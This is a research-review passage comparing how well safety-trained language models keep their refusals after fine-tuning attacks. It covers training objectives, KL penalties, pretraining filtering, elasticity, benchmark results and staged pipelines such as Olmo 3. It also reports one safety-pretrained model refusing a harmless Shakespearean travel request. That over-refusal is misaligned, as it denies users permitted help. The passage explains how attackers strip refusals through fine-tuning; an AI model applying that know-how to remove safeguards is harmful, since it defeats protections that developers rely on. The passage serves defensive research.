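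The divergence in the RL penalty can't exceed 1.61 here, the value it reaches when a model always refuses. A researcher who matched models on this divergence would treat the last two as equally strong, even though an attack that lowers the log-odds of refusal by 10 would leave one refusing 20% of the time and the other 99.98%. The reverse divergence distinguishes them. Researchers have to decide which quantity to match when they design the ablation, based on the question it is meant to answer.

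### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue roughly that distance from the starting model explains how much a model loses in later training, which would make the choice of algorithm matter less. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and old abilities. For the language models, the old abilities were general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO lost much less of the old abilities.

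The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the algorithm. They needed many training runs, so they built a small test with a three-layer network. They trained it to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only on whether a digit was odd or even, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. The KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains). Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

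The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention on the digit task, where Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels would require the smallest KL change. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on. An online method trains on answers to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, whereas an SFT data set can contain answers that the model would be very unlikely to produce.

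Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the advantage in their experiments. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by running GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. So β may matter less in practice than in the two-answer example, at least for preserving other abilities when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

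Chen and colleagues also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but KL predicted forgetting less consistently. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks. Across the two smallest models, the correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). The table gives some of the figures. The Self-SFT rows used the starting model's own correct answers for training, while the SFT rows used answers from a larger model.

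| Model and new task | Training | KL from the starting model | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | Self-SFT | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| | SFT | 1254.7 | 24.2 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO had by far the smallest KL and the smallest drop within each task, which fits *RL's Razor*. But between the two kinds of SFT, the larger KL went with the slightly smaller drop. KL predicts the drop even less well across tasks, since a KL of 3.0 came with a drop of 14 points in one case and a KL of 70.6 came with no drop in another. The correlation is weak partly because the scale of KL differs greatly across the three tasks, but taking the logarithm of KL only raises the correlation to 0.62. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples, which adds some noise.

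Neither study tried to remove a model's refusals, and none of the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tests them. Chen and colleagues included two safety data sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but their main measure averages the scores on these with scores on mathematics and general knowledge. A model that lost most of its safety and little else could have the same average as one that lost little safety and much of its other ability.

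If the new task is treated as the attack, the results suggest that fine-tuning damages refusals less when it changes the model less. That would help explain why some attacks are stronger than others, but it wouldn't show whether refusals learned through RL outlast those learned through SFT.

If the new task is the safety training itself, the results suggest that RL teaches refusals with less damage to other abilities, but they don't show that the refusals will last. A model that has moved only a short way from its starting point may be easier to move back, as in the example with β = 0.25, especially if later training tends to pull models towards their pretrained behaviour. I would not count RL's resistance to forgetting as evidence for durable refusals without an experiment that tries to remove them.

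### Six objectives at rising token budgets

The amount of training can also determine whether a study finds any difference between methods. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) took models that companies had already safety-trained and fine-tuned them on mathematics, engineering, legal or cybersecurity questions. They compared six training objectives at budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, using the same adapters and learning rate throughout, and tested the resulting models with five simple prompting attacks.

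For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the mathematics problems, ASR was similar for all six objectives at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, it had risen most steeply for SFT and DPO and was lowest for ORPO. Results for five models clustered by model at small budgets and began to cluster by objective only at 400,000 tokens. A study could therefore have reported that the objective makes no difference if it stopped at 50,000 tokens, or that it matters a great deal if it ran to 400,000.

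Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as identical across objectives, but the objectives did not receive the same information about safety. The table lists what each one received and the Llama model's ASR, averaged over all attacks and budgets.

| Objective | Safety information during fine-tuning | ASR after mathematics (%) | Mean ASR after the other three data sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 8.5 | 12.2 |
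| DPO | Unsafe answers as the rejected ones | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | Unsafe answers as the rejected ones | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A control token, such as one for "safe", before the prompt | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | Explicit requests for bad behaviour added to about half the prompts | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | No examples, but a penalty for leaving a reference model | 11.5 | 11.6 |

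ORPO's advantage over SFT could therefore come from training the model to avoid unsafe answers. But training on unsafe answers can't fully explain the results, because DPO used them too and its models still became more vulnerable with more training. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model while DPO lets it drift. However, their DPO formula omits the reference model that normally provides DPO's anchor. If their code follows the formula, the result may not apply to standard DPO.

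The averages also differ much less than the results at large budgets. On the three data sets other than mathematics, the objectives are practically tied, since the 95% intervals for the individual scores extend nearly 2 points either way. After training on mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest average even though its ASR rose most steeply, and KL-regularized fine-tuning has the highest even though the researchers describe it as limiting the rise. They used only one KL coefficient, 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have given a different result.

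Lower ASR sometimes came with weaker performance on the task. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems, while inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

Every model in this experiment had learned to refuse before the six objectives were applied, so Vennemeyer and colleagues compared how much different kinds of later training weaken existing safety. Someone choosing a method for the safety training itself would need the opposite design, with six ways of teaching refusals followed by the same attack on every model.

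### Two kinds of RL at the same KL

Sabbaghi and colleagues used a design of that kind for two forms of online RL. They compared GRPO with a modified version, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), using the same starting models and the same safety data. FRPO rewards a model for how well it would do after the worst change that later fine-tuning could make within a given KL distance ρ:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\ KL(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\ -\ \beta\,KL(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

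Here *Q* stands for any model that later fine-tuning might produce from π, and the limit ρ applies on average over prompts. Trying out every *Q* would be impractical, but the inner problem has a solution that needs only samples from π. In place of the average reward, FRPO maximizes

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

A small λ puts heavy weight on the worst answers, and as λ grows, FRPO's objective approaches GRPO's. In the two-answer example, raising the refusal rate from 93% to 99% adds only 0.06 to the average reward, but with λ = 0.2 it adds 0.30 to FRPO's objective. FRPO therefore rewards eliminating the last few harmful answers much more strongly than GRPO does.

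The safety data consisted of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B models with either GRPO or FRPO and tuned β so that every model ended at a per-token KL of about 0.1. At this point, the GRPO and FRPO models scored about equally well on safety. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on grade-school mathematics. In both cases, the FRPO models with λ = 0.2 kept more of their refusals. The Mistral FRPO models also did about as well on mathematics as the GRPO ones, so they hadn't kept more refusals simply by learning less.

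During the Alpaca fine-tuning, GRPO had the highest safety reward while the models were still close to their starting points, but fell behind as the KL grew. A test with very light fine-tuning would have favoured GRPO.

Two models trained with RL can perform equally well on a task and still differ widely in how much of that ability they keep after further fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on mathematical ability, models trained with GRPO and with FRPO at λ = 2 both solved 73.0% of a set of competition problems. After further fine-tuning on programming, the GRPO model solved 42.3% and the FRPO model 64.5%.

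Two smaller results concern choices that a model's description would probably omit. Within the range that preserved helpfulness and variety in the answers, a smaller β made FRPO's safety more durable, the same direction as in the two-answer example. The researchers think a looser penalty leaves more room to find a solution that withstands change. When they left out a correction for a small statistical bias in FRPO's estimates, the training curves looked the same, but the model became more harmful after later fine-tuning.

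The comparison slightly favours FRPO on Alpaca, because the researchers chose λ based on safety after fine-tuning on that data set, and GRPO has no equivalent setting. They kept the same λ for the grade-school mathematics, so that result is less affected by the tuning. When they instead used RL to make the models more helpful, smaller values of λ preserved more safety but produced less helpful models.

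All of this later training used ordinary data. FRPO prepares a model for changes within a limited KL distance, and an attacker who wants to remove its refusals can train it past that distance. The main deterrent is that aggressive fine-tuning may also damage the abilities the attacker wants to use.

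## Differences between base models

Sabbaghi and colleagues could compare two kinds of RL fairly because both started from the same models. Companies usually start from different base models, so safety can be easier to remove from one company's release than from another's even if their safety training is identical. The three base models that Nguyen and colleagues used, for instance, had attack success rates (ASRs) between 33.3% and 72.1% before any safety training.

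### Harmful knowledge

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets only what the model has learned. If the pretraining text contained nothing about modifying viruses, the model may comply with a request on the subject and still give a useless answer. A developer can therefore make a model harder to misuse by filtering its pretraining text, whatever method later trains it to refuse.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist on dual-use biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Filtering made the material substantially harder to teach, whereas attackers can usually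 undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. It did not reduce the models' general abilities. However, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Filtering seems much less effective against a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked another group's models, which were pretrained on text filtered for toxic and generally harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a filter can remove, while a tendency to comply requires no such knowledge and can emerge without those documents.

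If a judge counts only detailed and correct harmful answers as successes, a filtered base model will have a low attack success rate (ASR) and look durable, even if its refusals disappear after a few training steps. A researcher who doesn't know about the filtering could easily attribute the low ASR to safety training.

The effect of filtering may also depend on model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that predict protein sequences rather than text, ranging from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. It found that removing viral proteins from the training data hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Whether the same holds for language models and weapons-related text is an open question.

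### Refusals learned before post-training

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but found that they already represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the same direction that chat models use to refuse. Safety training therefore seemed to connect an existing representation to a new behavior.

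Some base models do refuse harmful queries, though. *SafeEvo* (2026) measured refusal rates between 15% and 48% for the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, it also found a circuit with less than 1% of the parameters that, on its own, refused every harmful query in a new set.

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any post-training, likely in part because developers now mix instruction-style data, which can include refusals, into the last part of pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because they considered it already safety-aligned. If they are right, a researcher who attributed all of a Qwen3 model's refusals to its post-training would be crediting the training method with refusals that came from the base model.

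Developers can also put refusals into pretraining deliberately. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web text to explain its dangers and turned some of it into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. These and other changes lowered the ASR of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which lowered the base model's ASR from 9.9% to 2.9% or 1.0%, depending on the version. It also found that the model from Maini and colleagues tended to refuse harmless requests. In one case, the model declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

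A low attack success rate (ASR) in a base model doesn't show that its refusals will last. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether refusals last in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The models that never received it saw only text that had passed a safety filter. All the models then received the same post-training, which included refusals, and one pass of fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics.

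The models differed most clearly after training on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the model given safety data from the 20% mark of pretraining stayed the safest. Among the base models, the one trained only on filtered text was the least safe, which fits the suspicion that filtering does little to reduce willingness to comply with harmful requests. So the same post-training can produce more or less durable refusals, depending on the pretraining text.

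The experiment doesn't fully separate the timing of the safety data from its amount, because a model that starts on the modified text at the 20% mark trains on twice as many tokens of it as one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. Their result is only indirect evidence about instruction data in commercial base models, because that data may enter much later than the 60% mark. *Similar Models Learn Differently* did vary the text at the end of pretraining, and found that the same DPO training then changed refusal rates by different amounts.

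Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions, could pass on refusals as well as knowledge. Little evidence exists about how it affects durability. O'Brien and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), who distilled models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered text. The small models lacked the unwanted ability and resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 500 steps. This shows that a distilled model does not always inherit everything its teacher knows, but the experiment did not examine whether it inherits refusals.

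### Base and post-trained models in *TamperBench*

Hossain and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions under strong attacks. Their 21 models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six on harmful data in different forms, and one altered its internal representations while it ran.

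The researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings for every pair of model and attack. They kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, provided the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could select models that complied with everything but were of little use to an attacker. For example, full fine-tuning on harmful data reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

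The cap is relative, so weaker models can lose fewer points. A model that starts at 59% can lose almost six points, while one that starts at 18% can lose fewer than two, or about ten of the 560 questions. For the weakest models, a few lucky or unlucky answers could change which attack settings qualify.

The StrongREJECT score measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over the malicious attacks, so model families differed little at that size.

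There was more variation among the smaller models. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after the malicious attacks, and its base model 0.84. The post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their bases, while the instruction-tuned Llama models were more harmful than theirs. Hossain and colleagues checked this with a second judge, a Gemma model fine-tuned to predict StrongREJECT scores. It gave lower scores overall but showed the same reversal:

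| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The components of the score suggest that the contrast between Qwen3 and Llama reflects how well the models answer questions, rather than post-training making Qwen3's refusals more durable and Llama's less so. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base both refused 10% of the time, but the instruction-tuned model's answers were slightly more specific (4.82 against 4.78 on a five-point scale) and slightly more convincing (4.75 against 4.71). Instruction tuning had apparently taught the model to answer questions well, and it kept this ability after the attack. In the sample of outputs that the researchers read, the base models often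 continued the user's prompt before answering it, or instead of answering it.

The instruction-tuned 1B Llama refused 12% of the time and the base version 20%. The instruction-tuned version's answers were also more specific, scoring 4.71 against 4.33. Because the refusal rates differed too, answer quality is a complete explanation only for the larger model.

Qwen3-4B differed from its base in the other direction, scoring lower because it refused more often (15% against 9%) and gave less specific and less convincing answers. StrongREJECT multiplies the share of answers that don't refuse by their rescaled quality, so each part's contribution can be estimated from the averages. If Qwen3-4B had refused only as often as its base, it would have scored about 0.81 instead of 0.76. More frequent refusals therefore account for roughly 60% of the gap, and weaker answers for the rest. At 8 billion parameters,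 the refusal rates were almost the same (11% and 10%), and most of the small difference in score came from answer quality.

Model size can mislead comparisons in the same way. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused at similar rates, and the smaller model scored lower because its answers were worse. In a limited test of larger models with one harmful fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for their 8B versions. Greater size therefore offered no protection, though these scores alone don't show whether the larger models refused less or answered better.

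Mistral's different starting scores make the increase in harmfulness after an attack a misleading measure of durability. Before any attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 and its base model scored 0.31. The base model was not usefully safer, since many of its replies were incoherent. After the worst attack, the instruction-tuned model reached 0.90, a rise of 0.26. The base model rose by at least 0.55, because every undefended model of this size reached 0.86 or more. Judged by the increase, the instruction-tuned model looks more than twice as durable, but it was among the most harmful models in the study after the attack. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. That study drew its main conclusions from base models the researchers had trained themselves, because the companies had not disclosed their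 alignment data or pipelines.

Comparing a post-trained model with its own base removes differences in pretraining, which is an advantage over comparing Llama with Qwen. But the post-trained model still differs from its base in training method, data, number of stages and amount of training, and it has also learned to follow instructions. The reversal between Llama and Qwen could come from any of these differences or from an interaction with the base model, so it is not evidence for or against SFT, DPO or online RL.

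### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return a safety-trained model to its pretrained behavior. If that is right, a model's answers after a fine-tuning attack may depend more on its base model than on the method used to train it to refuse.

Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it compactly. Suppose a model is fitted jointly to a huge pretraining data set, a much smaller alignment data set and a third set that is smaller still. As the third set grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, but compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor on the order of the ratio of the pretraining set's size to the alignment set's. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining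 text and 3 million tokens of alignment data, that ratio is a million. Ji and colleagues compare the data sets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that the texts in each set follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. The proof also treats the model as fitted to both sets at once, which seems at least as important a simplification. Developers train on pretraining text first and alignment data later, and the order and learning rates affect what a model retains. The ratio of a million is therefore not a forecast of how much faster refusals will disappear.

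Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. The first is that moving back towards the pretrained model should be easier than moving away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three data sets and saved three checkpoints from each run. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although two differences were smaller than 0.001. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier checkpoints write more predictable text, that could explain part of the result.

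The second consequence is a rebound. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, however, the model with the most safety data gave the fewest harmful answers after training on 100 harmful examples. More safety training may speed up the initial loss without always making the final model worse.

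Ji and colleagues studied the effect of size by repeating the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They studied the effect of pretraining volume using checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Larger models and later checkpoints lost their safety faster at first and then more slowly. The evidence on volume comes from one model over a 1.5-fold range, and checkpoints from one run can also differ in learning rate. This evidence is suggestive, but not enough to predict how two commercial models with different amounts of pretraining will compare.

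Later work supports the general tendency better than the specific law. Huang and colleagues trained base models on safe answers for different lengths of time and then on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their original safety level, however long the safety training had lasted. The amount of safety data is not the only factor, because models trained on less diverse data lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety level.

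They also found that after a model's safety had fallen back to its original level, the model relearned it faster if its first round of safety training had been longer. Such a model behaves like its base but still carries traces of the earlier training, which elasticity does not explain. These experiments covered only SFT, so they can't show whether refusals learned through DPO or online RL rebound in the same way.

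In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual training examples pull a model back towards its pretrained state. They fine-tuned safety-trained Qwen and Llama models on different selections of 3,000 harmless instructions. Examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, weakened safety the most. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they led to an ASR of 18.4%, against 5.8% for examples with moderate gradients. The model with the higher ASR was also closer to the pretrained one, with a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the other. But Bach and colleagues found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) between the large gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights, confined to parts of the last layer, and they call this support preliminary.

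Harmful fine-tuning can also make a chat model more harmful than its base model. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the chat model answered harmfully 87.9% of the time after six steps of harmful training, compared with 68.6% for its base model. A return to pretrained behavior can't explain all of that damage. Elasticity probably predicts the effects of light or harmless fine-tuning better than those of a determined attack.

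### When a ranking carries over to another base model

Changing the base model can reverse a ranking of methods only if some methods benefit more than others from a particular base. If every method's ASR is 20 points higher on one base than on another, the ranking stays the same. Hossain and colleagues found that Booster, a defence meant to make safety training withstand later fine-tuning, helped some models more than others, even with its settings tuned for each. Under a weakened attack, Qwen3-8B and the Llama-3-8B base model both scored 0.56 without the defence. Booster lowered the score to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 on Llama. A hypothetical defence that lowered both scores to 0.25 would rank above Booster on Llama and below it on Qwen.

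One reason to expect such differences is that base models start with different behavior. If DPO works better on models that already refuse some requests, a ranking of DPO and SFT found on such a model should not be expected to hold on one that refuses almost nothing. The ranking can also change between safety-trained models, as it did between Llama and Qwen for the DPO and SFT baselines of Chua and colleagues.

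Agreement across several base models is better evidence, but with only three, two methods would rank in the same order on all of them a quarter of the time even if the order on each were a coin toss. ORPO's advantage over SFT in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more convincing than agreement alone because it was large in most of the comparisons. In one test, however, it shrank from 33 points on Llama-3.1-8B to under 4 on Qwen3-8B, where the Qwen base had started with a much lower attack success rate.

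A ranking is most likely to carry over to a new base model when it holds by a wide margin on base models from different families, and when the new model resembles them in size, knowledge of the harmful subject and how often it refuses before safety training. The attack must also not push all the methods to nearly the same score. At scores of 0.82 to 0.85, which undefended models reached in *TamperBench*, a slight change in how well the models write could reverse the order of two methods.

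## Training pipelines that combine several methods

Companies usually apply several methods to a base model in sequence, but people often name the result after only one of them. An "RLHF model" has usually been through SFT first, and a "DPO model" may have started from an SFT checkpoint or from another company's finished assistant. A study that seems to compare SFT with DPO may therefore be comparing SFT with SFT plus DPO.

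### Recipes stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of the most open training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. The two main descendants of the 7-billion-parameter base model are Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

| Stage | Starts from | Prompts | Safety prompts |
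|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base model | 2.27 million | 89,642 (4.0%) |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) |
| Think RL | Think DPO | 104,869 | No safety category |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 2.15 million | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| Instruct RL | Instruct DPO | 171,950 | No safety category |

The stage names do not describe all the training a model has received. Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT model because this improved its benchmark scores, so the "SFT model" in the Instruct branch has been through two rounds of SFT on different data. The first round used DeepSeek R1's answers to the safety prompts, so Olmo learned some of its refusals by imitating a reasoning model trained with RL. The base model had also trained on instruction data and reasoning traces late in pretraining.

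The DPO pairs mainly contrast a capable model's answers with a weak one's, whereas the safety DPO described earlier contrasts refusals with harmful answers. For most pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The RL stage uses a modified GRPO without a KL penalty. It rewards correct mathematics, code that passes tests, answers that obey stated constraints, and chat answers that another model rates highly.

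Outsiders know much less about Qwen3 itself. Alibaba released the weights but not the pretraining data or a base version of the 32B model. Ettinger and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from the largest one. If the largest model learned some of its refusals through RL, a smaller one could have acquired them without any RL of its own.

A model's training history can also span two companies. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight reasoning model from 2026, builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Its refusals may come from Alibaba's training, the later reasoning training, or both.

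### How one stage changes the effect of another

Suppose a researcher could train all four combinations of SFT and DPO from one base model and attack each in the same way. These invented figures are the percentages of harmful answers after the attack:

| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 80 | 50 |
| With SFT first | 40 | 35 |

DPO lowers the rate by 30 points on its own but by only 5 points after SFT. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one treatment depends on whether the other is present. Its size here is

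$$(80-50)-(40-35)=25 \text{ points}$$

The combined model ended at 35%, rather than the 10% expected if the two effects had added up. Perhaps this is because both methods teach the model to open with a refusal, so the model has little left to learn from the second.

If one company releases the model at 40% as its SFT model and another releases the model at 35% as its DPO model, the DPO model will look more durable. But DPO alone would have left the rate at 50%, which is worse than SFT alone. Comparing the models by their labels therefore ranks the methods in the wrong order, and neither company has released the DPO-only model that would reveal the error.

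Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether the reduction in harmful answers is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. If the combined model had ended at 25%, DPO would have removed 30 points without SFT and 15 points with it, but 37.5% of the harmful answers in both cases. In the table, DPO removes 37.5% of the harmful answers on its own and 12.5% after SFT, so the interaction appears on both scales.

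One method can also make another more effective, as SFT might have done for DPO on the Portuguese model of Menezes and colleagues. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tried SFT, DPO and both on a small trainable patch attached to an existing model. SFT alone brought limited safety gains, DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text, and the combination produced fluent and safe answers. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), applying DPO after SFT had opposite effects on different models.

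Ettinger and colleagues filled in all four cells for DPO and RL in the 7B Think model, though they measured abilities rather than safety. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the scores were nearly additive:

| Training | Average score | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 70.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 73.4 |

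RL raised the average score by 1.8 points without DPO and by 1.4 points after it. But its effect on programming differed in direction, raising the score by 2.9 points without DPO and lowering it by 1.7 points after DPO. Repeated tests of the same model on this benchmark vary by only about 0.3 points, so testing noise probably doesn't explain the difference. The RL runs used slightly different data, because the researchers removed the problems that were easy for each starting model.

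### The order of the stages

The table of invented rates leaves out a fifth model, trained with DPO first and SFT second. It might end at 35% as well, or at 45% if SFT overwrites part of what the model learned from DPO.

Developers usually put SFT first and RL last. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that RL needs valid attempts to grade, and a short round of SFT can teach a model to produce them. It puts DPO before RL so that safety is in place before the model is optimized hard for task reward. Otherwise, RL may remove a safeguard if doing so slightly raises the completion rate. This advice is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison. A developer could equally argue for doing the safety training last, so that no later stage can erode it.

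*Similar Models Learn Differently* tested the effect of training order directly, although in pretraining. It trained copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. All the models then went through the same SFT and the same round of DPO, which rewarded helpfulness. DPO lowered refusal, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, by about 21 points in the models trained on the safety text last and about 36 points in those trained on it first.

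In the same experiments, GRPO triggered a loss of refusals, but earlier training largely determined the size of the loss. Two models with similar refusal rates after SFT received the same GRPO training on finding greatest common divisors, and both learned the task equally well. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the model whose pretraining had ended on web text, but by 6.1 points in the one whose pretraining had ended on safety text. In the DPO experiments, this protection almost disappeared when safety text made up only about 0.01% of pretraining, so briefly training on safety text at the end of a commercial pretraining run might do very little.

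### Olmo 3's safety after each stage

Latif and colleagues tested the released Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on harmful requests from two public sets, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Each model answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe. Latif and colleagues did not try to remove the refusals, so the rates of unsafe answers measure the models' safety as released, not how easily it can be removed.

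| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The final Instruct model was built by applying Think SFT, Instruct SFT and later stages ending in RL to the base model. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0% for the base model, 8.9% after Think SFT, 3.0% after Instruct SFT, 5.3% at the next stage and 3.9% after RL. Most of the drop came in Think SFT, a stage that the name "Instruct" does not suggest. A reader who compared only the base and final models might credit RL with a drop that happened before it. Some of the drop may also reflect the test format, since the base model received plain text to continue and the others received chat prompts.

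DPO raised the unsafe rate on both benchmarks in both branches. The increases on AILuminate were 4.1 and 4.4 points, which is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests. Compliance as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge also rose after DPO in both branches.

This doesn't show that DPO is bad for refusals in general. The strong model's answer to a harmful request may have been unsafe, and Ettinger and colleagues describe filtering the chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. Pairs in which a refusal is chosen over a harmful answer could have had the opposite effect, as they did in Chua and colleagues' experiments on Llama.

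The RL stage had less consistent results. In the Think branch, it lowered the unsafe rate on both benchmarks. In the Instruct branch, it led to about six fewer unsafe responses out of 436 on SORRY-Bench and about 11 more out of 1,200 on AILuminate. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Neither final model was as safe as the Instruct SFT checkpoint.

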